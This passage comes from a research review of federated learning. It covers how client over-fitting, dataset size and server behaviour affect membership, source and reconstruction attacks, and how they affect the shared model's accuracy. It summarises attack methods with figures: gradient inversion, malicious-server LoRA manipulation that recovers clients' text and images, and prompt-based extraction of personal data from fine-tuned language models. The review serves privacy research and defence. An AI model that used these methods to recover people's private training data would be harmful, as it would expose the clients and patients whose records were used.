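This score measures how unusual a client's curvature is, not just how high it is. Suppose nine clients have a largest eigenvalue of 10 and one has a largest eigenvalue of 1, with the traces in the same proportion. The client with the flattest loss surface, which is probably the least over-fitted, gets a score of 1 and the others get 1/9. That client then receives the heaviest penalty and a weight of zero in the average. The weights also ignore the number of records, so a small client with typical curvature counts as much as a large one.

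The server must receive a client's model before averaging it, so reweighting can't hide that model from the server and can only affect later rounds. Consistent with this, server weighting alone left the coefficient of variation on the activity data almost unchanged, at 0.93 against 0.94 for ordinary federated averaging, and the gap grew from 48 to 55 points.

### The size of FinP's gains

Zhao and colleagues tested the full method on three datasets. The activity data came from the phones of 30 volunteers, each treated as a client. For FEMNIST, each of ten clients had one writer's characters. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients with α = 0.5. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a slower variant in which the server weights clients by how far their updates are from the average:

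| Data and method | Mean attack success | Coefficient of variation | Gap between clients | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, ordinary averaging | 19.34% | 0.94 | 48 points | 76.97% |
| Activity, FinP | 19.29% | 0.89 | 48 points | 76.09% |
| FEMNIST, ordinary averaging | 39.26% | 0.305 | 40 points | 65.04% |
| FEMNIST, FinP, β = 0.5 | 37.02% | 0.305 | 37 points | 64.23% |
| FEMNIST, FinP, β = 1 | 30.69% | 0.408 | 41 points | 60.11% |
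| CIFAR-10, small network, ordinary averaging | 40.91% | 0.23 | 29 points | 62.37% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, FinP, β = 0.3 | 31.85% | 0.31 | 31 points | 63.81% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56, ordinary averaging | 30.86% | 0.33 | 33 points | 76.45% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet56, FinP | 10.07% | 0.35 | 12 points | 78.47% |

On the activity data, where the risk was most unequal, FinP made almost no difference. Random guessing among 30 clients would succeed 3.3% of the time, and the attack still succeeded nearly six times as often.

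FinP worked much better with ResNet56, a deeper network. The attack's accuracy fell to chance and the model became slightly more accurate. The headline claim of a 57% reduction in inequality comes from this experiment, although it assumes an initial gap of 28 points and the results table gives 33. The coefficient of variation did not fall, so the gap shrank because the attack stopped working against nearly every client. With the small network, FinP reduced the average risk by nine points but left it slightly less evenly distributed. At β = 0.5, the small network failed to learn at all.

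On FEMNIST, Zhao and colleagues report that mean attack success fell by 8.57 points with accuracy comparable to ordinary training. But that reduction occurred at β = 1, where accuracy fell by about five points and the coefficient of variation rose by a third. The milder setting reduced accuracy by less than one point but lowered mean attack success by only about two points. Overall, the evidence that FinP reduces average risk is stronger than the evidence that it distributes risk fairly.

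Differential privacy had mixed effects on fairness in the same experiments. On the activity data, a medium amount of noise raised the coefficient of variation to 1.15 and cut accuracy to 42%. On FEMNIST, the smallest amount of noise tested reduced the gap from 40 to 26 points and the coefficient from 0.305 to 0.272, but also cut accuracy to 50%.

### Small clients or unusual ones?

Zhao and colleagues argue that the exposed clients are those with unusual data, such as a person with a physical disability whose movements differ from those of most users. This is plausible, but their experiments can't separate the effect of unusual data from that of small datasets. The researchers do not relate each client's risk to its number of records, and in their CIFAR-10 partition the mix of classes varies between clients, as quite possibly does the number of records.

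Németh and colleagues found that clients with smaller datasets were more exposed to membership inference even when clients had the same mix of classes. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues made this comparison for source inference, where the result might not hold.

Source inference attributes a record to the client whose model has the lowest loss on it. When all clients train for the same number of epochs, a small client's model usually stays closer to the shared model. Suppose the shared model has a loss of 0.9 on a scan from a clinic with 60 records. The clinic's training reduces this to 0.7, but a hospital with 600 other scans improves the model more generally and reaches 0.6 on the same scan. The server would wrongly name the hospital as the source. If both clients instead train for the same number of steps, the clinic uses each record ten times as often as the hospital does,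 and its loss on the scan could easily be the lowest.

Knowing the clients' sizes would also make the server less likely to name the clinic. A training record chosen at random from these two clients has a 91% chance of belonging to the hospital. In the Bayesian formula, λ for the clinic is therefore 1/11 instead of 1/2, so the clinic's model needs a loss advantage of about 2.3γ for the clinic to have a 50% probability of being the source. Hu and colleagues treat all clients as equally likely sources and test the same number of records from each, so their results do not include this effect.

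Some evidence suggests that unusual data increase privacy risk. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) tests attacks that infer whether any of a person's data was in the federation, even when the attacker does not have the exact records. The attacks worked well on FEMNIST, where each person has distinctive handwriting, and less well on a dataset from Shakespeare's plays, in which different people's data are almost alike. However, the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the attacks do not identify which client holds the data.

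A study with a crossed design like that of Hussaini and colleagues could answer the question for source inference if it reported attack success separately for each client and repeated the comparison with fixed epochs and fixed steps.

*PQFed* (Yue, Li and colleagues, 2025) helps a client find partners with similar data before federated training begins. Each client reduces every image to 50 numbers, adds noise and sends the result to the server. A membership attack on these numbers gave similar results for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. At a false positive rate of 5%, it identified about 7–8% of members when the privacy parameter epsilon was 1 or less, about 20% at 10, and nearly all at 100. This might seem to be evidence against unequal risk, because the risk depended mainly on the amount of noise, with no sign that it fell more heavily on some clients.

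The PQFed test could hardly have found a difference in risk between clients, because Yue and colleagues pooled the images and split them at random into two halves, which left no large, small or unusual clients to compare. The attack looked for each image's features among the noisy features and did not use a trained model, so over-fitting could not have affected the result. PQFed is therefore not evidence against the claim that over-fitted clients are more exposed.

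### Over-fitting induced by a dishonest server

In most experiments, over-fitting changes along with the data, the network or the training schedule. In *Poison to Detect*, El Mestari, Zuziak and Lenzini studied an attacker who causes it on purpose. A dishonest server sends most clients the normal shared model, but sends a chosen client a model built only from that client's own update. The client therefore continues training from its own previous model, without the averaging that would normally pull the model back towards other clients' data. Over several rounds, the model fits that client's records more and more closely.

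They ran the loss-threshold membership attack on the chosen client's model under honest and dishonest averaging. The AUC measures how well an attack ranks members above non-members, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Here are the results in order of the generalisation gap:

| Data | Server | Generalisation gap | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Honest | 0.048 | 0.511 |
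| Satellite images | Honest | 0.161 | 0.504 |
| Satellite images | Dishonest | 0.740 | 0.655 |
| Handwritten digits | Dishonest | 0.856 | 0.701 |
| Tissue images | Honest | 0.965 | 0.751 |
| Tissue images | Dishonest | 2.619 | 0.969 |

This is strong evidence that over-fitting causes leakage. Within each dataset, only the averaging changed, and both the gap and the attack's success rose. Across datasets, ranking the results by gap also gives almost the same order as ranking them by attack success. Tissue images under an honest server had a slightly larger gap than digits under a dishonest one, and leaked slightly more. Whether the gap arose naturally or through manipulation apparently made little difference.

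The experiment shows that averaging with other clients can protect a client. This should help small clients most when the server weights clients by size, but the experiment does not vary the size of the client's dataset. It also does not show which individual records became exposed, because AUC is a poor measure of attack success at very low false positive rates.

A client can't reliably detect the manipulation from its own generalisation gap alone, because unusual data can produce a large gap even when the server is honest. El Mestari and colleagues propose that clients add a harmless signal of their own and check how much of it remains in the model the server returns. A client can deliberately mislabel a few examples of its rarest class, add a small mark to some images and train the model to associate it with a particular label, or add a faint secret pattern to its update. An honest server's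 averaging dilutes the signal, so if it comes back almost undiminished, the server has probably returned the client's own model.

With five clients and one target, all three methods detected the manipulation within one or two rounds. The secret pattern was the most accurate, with no errors on four of the five datasets. When the server targeted three of seven clients together, their updates diluted one another's signals, and the pattern failed on those same four datasets. Wrong labels worked best in that setting, but they can make the shared model less accurate. In one test where half of 20 clients used them heavily, accuracy fell by about two percentage points.

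A client with unusual data may also get false alarms. If no other client has similar records, nothing in the average counteracts its signal, and the returned model can resemble its own even when the server is honest. El Mestari and colleagues suggest looking for a sudden jump in the signal, which is more typical of manipulation. Secure aggregation would prevent this form of the attack, because the server could not separate one client's update from the sum.

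## Reconstruction of private data from updates and models

A reconstruction attack recovers the content of a record the attacker does not have, such as a patient's X-ray or a line from an email. In membership and source inference, the attacker already has the record and learns something about where it was used. Attackers can reconstruct data from client updates or from the model itself, and over-fitting affects the two methods differently.

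In gradient inversion, the attacker, usually the server, searches for inputs that would have produced the update a client sent during training. This can work the first time a client uses a record, before any model has memorised it. Extraction recovers training data from a trained model, so it depends on the model having memorised that data.

### Why an update from one example reveals it

Take a single neuron that computes z = w·x + b from an input x. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to z. The chain rule gives

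$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}=\delta\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b}=\delta.$$

Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x. For example, if an image has two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.8, and δ is 0.5, the gradients are 0.1 and 0.4 for the weights and 0.5 for b. Anyone who sees these three numbers can divide 0.1 and 0.4 by 0.5 to recover the brightness of both pixels.

If the client averages the gradients of B examples, the same division gives

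$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\delta_j x_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\delta_j}.$$

Adding a second image with pixels 0.6 and 0.4 and a δ of 0.3 gives the server 0.35 and 0.65, a blend that matches neither image. With 100 images, the blend reveals very little about any one of them.

Averaging gradients over a few images offers limited protection, because a real layer has many neurons and each neuron's gradient blends the images differently. If there are many more neurons than images, an attacker may be able to separate the images again. If only one image in the batch activates a neuron, that neuron's gradient reveals the image exactly. Such neurons are less common in larger batches.

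In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that the division recovers the input to a fully connected layer anywhere in the network, as long as δ is nonzero for at least one neuron. For image networks, which usually begin with convolutional layers, they used a search instead. The attacker starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the image until that gradient points in the same direction as the observed one.

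A client with one record sends an update computed from that record alone. No other records are averaged in, so the record is exposed whether or not the client's model over-fits.

### Well-fitted records have small gradients

Over-fitting can make gradient inversion harder. When a model fits a record well, δ is close to zero, and so is the record's gradient. If δ is exactly zero, the record adds nothing to the update and the server cannot recover it.

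If δ is small but not zero, it still cancels in the division, but gradient errors affect the result more. An error of 0.0001 in a weight's gradient changes the reconstructed pixel by 0.0002 when δ = 0.5, but by 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range, when δ = 0.0005.

In a batch, the records that the model fits worst dominate the blend. If one record has a δ of 0.5 and nine others each have a δ of 0.005, the first makes up 92% of the blend. A model that fits nine patients well and a tenth badly would therefore mainly expose the tenth.

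Geiping and colleagues compared reconstructions from networks before and after training, scoring them by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels (dB). At 20 dB, the typical error in a pixel is 10% of the brightness range, and at 14 dB it is about 20%. On CIFAR-10, training reduced the score from 19.8 to 14.0 dB for a ResNet, a deep image network, while a smaller network scored about 18 dB both times. The reconstructions from the trained ResNet looked better than those from the untrained one, despite their lower score.

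The attacked images came from the validation set, which the networks had not trained on, so the comparison shows the effect of training in general rather than of over-fitting to those images.

### Number of images, batch size and local steps

In federated averaging, the server sees only the total change after several local steps. Geiping and colleagues handled this by simulating the client's steps as part of the search. They assumed that the attacker knew the labels, and in batches they used images from different classes. The results below are averages for CIFAR-10 images and an untrained convolutional network:

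| Images at the client | Batch size | Epochs | Local steps | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25.1 dB |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16.9 dB |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 16.5 dB |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 16.6 dB |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 14.7 dB |

Increasing the number of images from one to eight made reconstruction much worse. Repeating the same batch five times did not, and even 100 steps on a single image gave no protection. Splitting eight images into batches of two lowered the reconstruction score somewhat. In a separate test with a single batch of 100 images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed the object.

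*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) used a setup closer to a medical federation. Eight clients each had 8, 32, 128 or 512 chest X-rays, split equally between normal and COVID-positive images, so label skew can't explain differences between them. These clients trained with batches of four or eight. A ninth client had a single X-ray. All nine trained a pretrained ResNet for one epoch in each of 100 rounds.

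The attack begins with an average chest X-ray from a public collection. Hatamizadeh and colleagues counted a reconstruction as leakage only if it resembled a real training image more closely than this starting image did. By that standard, only the client with one image leaked data, and even the client with eight images in a single batch did not.

The ninth client differed from the others in number of images, batch size and number of steps. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested larger batches with a single step, and more steps with one image per batch. Each change made reconstruction worse.

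If the server weights clients by dataset size, the ninth client supplies less than 0.1% of the new shared model. Its image can hardly have affected what the other clients received, but the server could still reconstruct the image from that client's update.

Reconstructions also became clearer in later rounds, which seems to conflict with the argument about small gradients. Hatamizadeh and colleagues suggest that the shared model had learned more useful features by then, and that images with an unusually high loss stood out more. For the larger clients, the late reconstructions looked like real chest X-rays but matched no training image, so a realistic reconstruction does not prove a leak.

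*Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy* (Zhu, Huang and Xie, 2024) tested nine attacks under ordinary training conditions. In the basic setting, 100 clients had about 500 images each and trained for one epoch with batches of ten. Most attacks failed. The method of Geiping and colleagues produced some vaguely recognisable images, but it produced only blocks of colour when clients had ten times as much data, used batches of 50 or trained for five epochs.

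One attack that used a pretrained image generator seemed to do well in all these conditions. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the generator with an untrained one, the attack no longer produced such images. The pretrained generator had been producing plausible pictures of the right kind of object from its own training, using little information from the client's update.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no existing attack can effectively breach clients' data in realistic settings, but their results include an exception that matters for small clients. With 1,000 clients holding about 50 images each, and a simple network with one hidden layer, an attack called DLF recovered private images in high quality. When clients had about 500 images each, the same attack on the same network produced barely recognisable images. The high-quality recovery required a very low learning rate, and the simple network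 reached only 51% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86% for a ResNet, so a real federation would be unlikely to choose it.

Geiping and colleagues found that training for five local epochs gave no protection, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that more local epochs gave a great deal. The results probably differ because the eight images in the first study formed one batch, so every step used the same images. With hundreds of images in shuffled batches, the attacker also has to work out which images were used together at each step. A client with less than one batch of data does not get this protection, however many epochs it trains for.

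### Updates from LoRA

With LoRA, a client sends gradients for a few small matrices instead of the whole network, so an attacker gets much less information. Two 2026 studies show that a server with some control over the model can still reconstruct the client's private data.

*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) assumes a malicious server that sends clients a pretrained model and LoRA matrices that it has altered so that each column of a LoRA matrix receives a gradient dominated by one token (a word or part of a word). The number of columns equals the LoRA rank, so a rank of four exposes four tokens per layer. The server can recover more of the text by assigning different tokens to different layers.

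An earlier attack, DAGER, works only if the text has no more tokens than the LoRA rank. Sami and colleagues' attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly at rank four with three of the four language models they tried, and about 90% as well with the fourth. It worked as well at rank two with several layers as at rank 16 with one, so choosing a low rank doesn't stop it.

The attack still recovered a smaller share of tokens from larger batches. Across five datasets, it recovered 98–100% from batches of eight texts, 86–91% from batches of 16, 60–66% from batches of 32 and 42–52% from batches of 64. A client with only eight texts cannot fill a larger batch, so it cannot get this protection.

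This attack does not depend on over-fitting. The server needs only one round, which can be the first. The altered model is not designed to do the client's task well, so a client that checked the model's accuracy might notice the change, but the server may already have the text by then.

In *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use positional embeddings to record where each patch belongs. LoRA normally freezes these embeddings, so reconstructed images tend to have patches in the wrong places. In the paper's attack, the server gives clients an architecture with trainable positional embeddings in every layer, then uses the gradients of these embeddings to help put the patches back in order. A pretrained generator keeps the result looking like a natural image.

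For one CIFAR-10 image and one local step, this raised the PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 dB, which reduces the typical pixel error from about 16% to 5% of the brightness range. The PSNR rose from 11.7 to 19.5 dB on photographs of faces and from 9.0 to 20.8 dB on photographs of cars. PSNR compares each reconstruction with the client's actual image, so a generator that invented a plausible face would not score well.

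The attack was much weaker against a client that took several steps. With 16 images and two to eight local steps, the PSNR was only 13.1 to 13.6 dB, a typical error of more than 20%, and it did not fall as the number of steps grew. With a single step, batches of four gave 21.0 dB, but the attack's advantage over the older one shrank at batches of 16 and 32.

Badiya and colleagues describe the server as honest but curious, because it follows the training protocol and the extra embeddings improve the model's accuracy. Geiping and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which an honest server may not change the architecture to suit an attack. Clients would have little reason to refuse a model that performs better, though they could refuse one that performs badly, as in MineGrad.

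As of late 2026, a server that manipulates the model can recover a great deal of private data from small LoRA updates. Secure aggregation would hide individual updates from the server, but a small client would still depend on other clients' updates to dilute its own. When the server did not manipulate the model, attacks in these experiments recovered little from clients that had hundreds of images and trained for many local steps.

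### Reconstruction from trained classifiers

In the second route, the attacker needs only the parameters of a finished model. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) showed in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* that these can be enough to recover training images.

They rely on a theorem about networks that separate two classes, labelled +1 and −1. If such a network fits all its training examples and training continues for long enough, its parameters θ approach, up to a scaling factor, a solution of

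$$\theta=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x_i),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0.$$

Here Φ is the network's output, and y_i is the label of example x_i. The coefficient λ_i is zero except for the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. For a linear classifier, Φ = θ·x and its gradient is x, so the parameters are a weighted sum of training examples. In a deeper network, they are a weighted sum of the gradients of Φ at those examples. The attacker searches for images and coefficients that make this sum match the model's parameters.

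This helps explain why a record can remain in the model even when the loss gradients vanish. The formula uses the gradient of the output Φ, not of the loss. A perfectly fitted record no longer changes the model, but the parameters still contain its earlier contribution.

The equation also shows why a small training set matters. Each parameter gives the attacker one equation, and each image adds one unknown for every pixel value and one for its weight. Haim and colleagues used a network with about 4.07 million parameters for CIFAR-10, where an image adds 3,073 unknowns. With 500 images, there are about 2.7 times as many equations as unknowns. Above roughly 1,300 images, there would be fewer equations than unknowns. This count is only a guide, because the equations are nonlinear and may have more than one solution.

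In the experiments, the networks learned to distinguish animals from vehicles, or odd from even digits, from up to 500 training images. Dozens of the reconstructed images closely resembled real ones. Reconstruction became harder as the number of training images grew, and the good reconstructions were of examples near the class boundary, as the theory predicts.

The networks had over-fitted considerably. Those trained on 500 images classified all of them correctly, but only 77.6% of new CIFAR-10 images and 88.0% of new digits. The theorem requires a perfect fit to the training data, but a network that achieved this and also generalised well would satisfy it too.

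A hospital that fine-tuned a model on 200 X-rays until it made no errors, then published it, would meet some of these conditions but probably not the others. Haim and colleagues trained simple, fully connected networks for a million epochs, starting from very small weights in the first layer, and both choices improved the reconstructions. They found convolutional networks harder to attack. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) and *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes, though the latter still used images no larger than 32 by 32 pixels. None of these experiments used federated averaging.

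### Text from federated language models

A language model can reproduce training data by generating text, so an attacker doesn't need to solve equations to recover it. In the memorisation experiments by Guo and colleagues described earlier, the attacker is one of four clients and uses the shared model it receives in each round.

In one test, the attacker gave the model no text and had it write 30 passages per round, some of which nearly copied training emails. When the attacker supplied most of an email, the share of nearly perfect continuations in the last ten rounds rose with model size, from 1.0% for 1 billion parameters to 1.2% for 3 billion, 1.5% for 8 billion and 2.0% for 13 billion. Larger models also reached a lower training loss.

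The attacker can do better by comparing the shared models from two successive rounds. If a word's probability rose between the two, the latest training data may contain it, so the attacker favours that word when generating text. This increased leakage by 13.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model when the attacker supplied part of the email. A client that joins every round therefore has an advantage over an outsider who sees only the final model.

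Guo and colleagues also checked by hand for names, dates, email addresses, telephone numbers and web links. The 8-billion-parameter model had correctly reproduced 14 of 84 such items (17%) after three rounds and 44 of 118 (37%) after 60 rounds. These figures cover only the 30% of passages that the model reconstructed best, so the share across all the training data would be lower.

With LoRA, the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models leaked little throughout training. The 13-billion-parameter model began to leak soon after training started, and the 8-billion-parameter model began later. But the smaller models' training loss stayed high, so they leaked little partly because they had learned less.

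Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report far more extraction in *Simple Yet Effective*. Five clients fine-tuned language models on Chinese legal documents with LoRA for ten rounds. One client then tried to extract personal information, such as names, addresses and birthdays, that appeared in another client's documents but not in its own. Its prompts were the passages that came before personal information in its own documents.

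The attacker obtained 20% to 31% of the victim's 8,870 items, depending on the model, with about 71,000 prompts and 15 answers to each. With about 3 million prompts and a model that the attacker had fine-tuned further, it obtained 56.6%, which took about 45 million answers, or about 9,000 per item found.

It is doubtful that most of these items came from the federated training. Hu and colleagues also attacked the original models, before any fine-tuning. The totals below follow from the overlaps they report:

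| Model and prompts | Items found before fine-tuning | Items found after fine-tuning | Found both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1-8B, standard prompts | 2,319 | 2,483 | 1,801 |
| Qwen1-8B, frequent prompts | 4,919 | 5,165 | 4,611 |
| Baichuan2-7B, standard prompts | 2,566 | 2,568 | 2,161 |

Fine-tuning Baichuan2 on the clients' documents increased the total by two items. The fine-tuned version produced 407 items that the original did not, which Hu and colleagues cite as evidence of memorisation. But the original also produced 405 that the fine-tuned version did not, and two runs of the same model would give somewhat different lists because the models choose words partly at random.

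They then replaced the personal information in the training documents with asterisks and trained Qwen1-8B again. The attack still found 22.7% of the items, compared with 22.9% before. Hu and colleagues suggest that the original models' training data already included these public legal documents, and that their own labelling had missed some personal information. Some matches may also be due to chance, because a model that produces millions of names and birthdays will sometimes produce correct ones.

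A test meant to rule out earlier exposure used two models that had not been pretrained on Chinese legal documents. After one round of federated fine-tuning, the attack found 23% and 26% of the items. This makes it less likely that earlier exposure fully explains the attack's success, but it does not rule out guessing. Testing the same two models before fine-tuning would show how much the training added.

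Neither study compared clients of different sizes, so neither shows whether small clients leak more of their data. The clients in *Simple Yet Effective* had similar amounts of data, and each could extract between 10.8% and 13.3% of any other client's items with 10,000 prompts.

### How far over-fitting explains reconstruction

Small clients are at greater risk from gradient inversion because few records contribute to each update, not because their models over-fit. A client with one X-ray is exposed after a single training step, before its model has had time to over-fit. A model that already fits the X-ray well may reveal less about it.

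Extraction from a trained model fits the claim that over-fitting harms privacy better than reconstruction from updates does, because the model must have memorised some of its training data. Haim and colleagues provide the clearest support, having extracted training images from networks that fitted a few hundred images perfectly after very long training. But Guo and colleagues extracted text that clients had trained on only once, so brief training does not make a client's records safe.

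The difference also affects how long a small client should train. Shorter training gives the model less opportunity to memorise records, but for a client with many batches it may also make the update easier to invert. If the result of Geiping and colleagues carries over to trained networks, a client whose whole dataset fits in one batch does not face this trade-off, because extra epochs would not hide its records from the server.

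## How local over-fitting affects the shared model

An over-fitted client harms other clients' predictions only if the damage survives averaging. Whether it seems to survive depends partly on the test data. Researchers use three kinds:

- **Unseen data from participating clients:** new X-rays from the hospitals that took part in training.
- **The pooled distribution:** one test set that mixes data from all participating clients.
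- **Clients that never took part:** X-rays from a hospital that joined no round.

The shared model's accuracy on the pooled test set equals its average accuracy on the clients' own test sets, if each client is weighted by its share of the pooled set. For a hospital's local model, the two figures can differ greatly, because the model may do well on that hospital's patients and badly on those of other hospitals.

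### Two generalisation gaps

Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat the participating clients as a sample from a larger population of clients, and each client's records as a sample from its own distribution. The shared model can over-fit to either sample. Let L_train be its average loss on the training records, L_seen its loss on unseen records from the same clients, and L_new its loss on records from clients that never took part. Then

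$$L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{train}}=\underbrace{(L_{\text{new}}-L_{\text{seen}})}_{\text{participation gap}}+\underbrace{(L_{\text{seen}}-L_{\text{train}})}_{\text{out-of-sample gap}}.$$

*Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that the out-of-sample gap is the average of the participating clients' generalisation gaps. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to more levels of sampling, which could represent, for example, hospitals within regions.

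To measure both gaps, Yuan and colleagues hold out some clients entirely, then hold out some of the records at each remaining client. They report these accuracies for federated training:

| Task | Training records | Unseen records, same clients | New clients | Out-of-sample gap | Participation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.9% | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Digits and letters | 91.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% | 5.5 | 0.9 |
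| CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 83.3% | 81.6% | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 57.2% | 54.2% | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 58.8% | 56.5% | 56.2% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.2% | 0.9 | 0.3 |

Centralised training produced similar gaps, such as 40.2 and 4.3 points on CIFAR-100. Most of the over-fitting in these experiments therefore came from having a limited set of records rather than from dividing them among clients.

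Yuan and colleagues also prove that the participation gap is zero if all clients draw their data from the same distribution. Therefore, if pure quantity skew harms the shared model's performance, it must do so equally on new clients and on unseen data from the old ones.

Label skew also produced a surprisingly small participation gap. Yuan and colleagues divided handwritten digits among simulated clients, using a Dirichlet distribution to set each client's mix of digits. The clients' labels differed more than those of real writers, but the participation gap was much smaller than with real writers. They explain this by the fact that a simulated client with mostly sevens has sevens in every handwriting style, whereas a real writer has only one style, so a few simulated clients cover nearly everything a new one could bring.

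The performance gap between participating and new clients reappeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when similar-looking images were grouped within each class and each client received related groups. An experiment with an ordinary Dirichlet partition may therefore miss harm to new clients, even if it holds some clients out.

### Drift, forgetting and averaging

Federated averaging can be rewritten in terms of Δ_k, the change that client k makes to the shared model w_t in a round. With weights p_k that add up to one, the server calculates

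$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_k p_k\,\Delta_k.$$

Part of Δ_k improves the model for everyone, and part fits peculiarities of client k's records. The useful parts tend to point the same way and add up, while the peculiar parts partly cancel, though less so when clients have different kinds of data. Li and colleagues describe the result as drift, in which each local model moves towards the best parameters for its own client and the average may end up far from the best parameters for all clients together.

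More local training allows more drift. On CIFAR-10 with two classes per client, Li and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell sharply when clients trained for 80 epochs per round. *Benchmarking FedAvg and FedCurv for Image Classification Tasks* also found that performance often depended on the number of local epochs.

A model that drifts during local training also forgets what it learned from other clients. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Acceleration of Federated Learning with Alleviated Forgetting in Local Training*. They calculated the shared model's loss on data from one round's clients, let the next round's clients train it, and then calculated the loss of the resulting local models on the same data. On handwritten digits, with only one or two classes per client, the loss rose considerably. Training on a client that had only sevens, for example, made the model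 worse at recognising the digits it had learned from other clients.

Another of their experiments separates the effect of having few images from that of having few classes. They divided CIFAR-10 among 10,000 clients with five images each and compared ordinary federated averaging with a version in which each client takes just one step per round:

| Each client's five images | One local step | Ordinary federated averaging |
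|---|---|---|
| Random classes | 48.3% | 57.6% |
| All from one class | 44.9% | 37.1% |

Training longer on five images helped when their classes were random but did harm when they all came from one class, so a small dataset alone did not make longer local training counterproductive. Longer training still had a drawback, because FedReg, a method that Xu and colleagues designed to reduce forgetting, improved accuracy to 71.5% with random classes and 61.6% with one class. FedReg also trains on altered copies of the images, so reduced forgetting may not explain the whole improvement.

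Hussaini and colleagues measured accuracy at different stages of a round, in the crossed experiment described earlier. Their 100 clients trained on CIFAR-10 for five local epochs in each of 100 rounds. The study calls accuracy on the pooled test set "out-of-distribution generalization", although when all clients have the same class mix, the pooled data have the same distribution as each client's own. The table also includes a more extreme condition with two classes per client:

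| Clients' data | Shared model, pooled data | After local training, own data | After local training, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes and class mixes | 64.8% | 58.8% | 59.1% |
| Unequal sizes only | 67.1% | 60.8% | 60.6% |
| Unequal class mixes only | 62.3% | 64.9% | 49.6% |
| Both unequal | 62.8% | 65.1% | 50.4% |
| Two classes per client | 31.1% | 88.0% | 17.5% |

In the first two rows, clients had the same mix of classes, so they had nothing to gain from specialising. Local training lowered their accuracy by about six points, even on their own unseen data, as over-fitting would. Averaging evidently reversed this loss, because the shared model was more accurate than the local models. With unequal class mixes, local training raised accuracy on a client's own data by about 2.6 points but lowered it on the pooled data by 12.7.

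Hussaini and colleagues also let clients keep part of their local model when they received the shared one. When client datasets differed only in size, the shared model's final accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.8% if clients kept 10% of their own parameters, to 57.7% at 50% and to 49.7% at 90%. Frequent and complete averaging kept the shared model accurate in these conditions. When each client had data from two classes, keeping 75% of local parameters raised the shared model's accuracy instead, from 31.1% to 45.6%.

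### The weight of one small client

Suppose ten clients hold 10,000 examples between them, and one of the ten has only 20. Weighting by dataset size gives that client a weight of 20/10,000, or 0.2%. If its training moves a parameter from 1 to 2 while the other clients leave it at 1, the shared model's value becomes 1.002. With equal weights, the small client's weight is 10% and the shared value becomes 1.1, so the same over-fitting has fifty times the effect.

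A simple model shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose each client only estimates an average, such as a typical blood pressure, from n_k measurements with variance σ². Its estimate has an error variance of σ²/n_k, so the combined estimate has

$$\text{error variance}=\sigma^2\sum_k\frac{p_k^2}{n_k}.$$

Weighting clients by size gives a variance of σ²/10,000, the same as if all the data were in one place. If the other nine clients are equally large, weighting all ten equally makes the variance about 5.8 times as large, as if the federation had only 1,720 examples. Leaving out the small client would give a lower variance than this equal weighting.

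Without secure aggregation, the server receives the small client's whole update before multiplying it by the client's weight of 0.002, so the low weight does not protect the client's records from the server. Those records may be badly exposed even though the client's over-fitting has almost no effect on the shared model. Good accuracy in the shared model is therefore no evidence that small clients' records are safe.

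A small client's low weight protects the shared model only if larger clients hold most of the data. If 500 clients have 20 examples each, each has a weight of 0.2%, but together they determine the whole model. Li and colleagues found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell significantly as they divided the data among more clients, which they attribute to over-fitting on small local datasets. But they kept the number of rounds at 50, and clients with less data take fewer steps per round. With their settings, increasing the number of clients from ten to 100 would reduce each client's steps per round from about 790 to 80, so accuracy may have fallen because the shared model had too little training.

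Yuan and colleagues found that training on many small clients can produce a better model than training on a few larger ones. They kept the total number of handwritten digits the same and compared training on 5% of the clients, with 128 examples each, to training on up to 80% of them, with eight each. The model did better as the data was spread across more clients, both on new clients and on unseen data from participating ones. Additional handwriting styles evidently helped more than additional examples from the same writers.

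### Accuracy when only client sizes differ

The evidence is fairly consistent that quantity skew alone does little harm to federated averaging when the server weights clients by dataset size. Li and colleagues report "almost no accuracy loss" and attribute this to the weighting. On Covtype, a forest dataset, accuracy was 88.1% with unequal client sizes and 87.9% with equal ones. Adding quantity skew to feature skew also made little further difference. Label skew did the most harm when each client had data from only one class, but even a milder Dirichlet split of the labels lowered federated averaging's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.4% to 68.2%.

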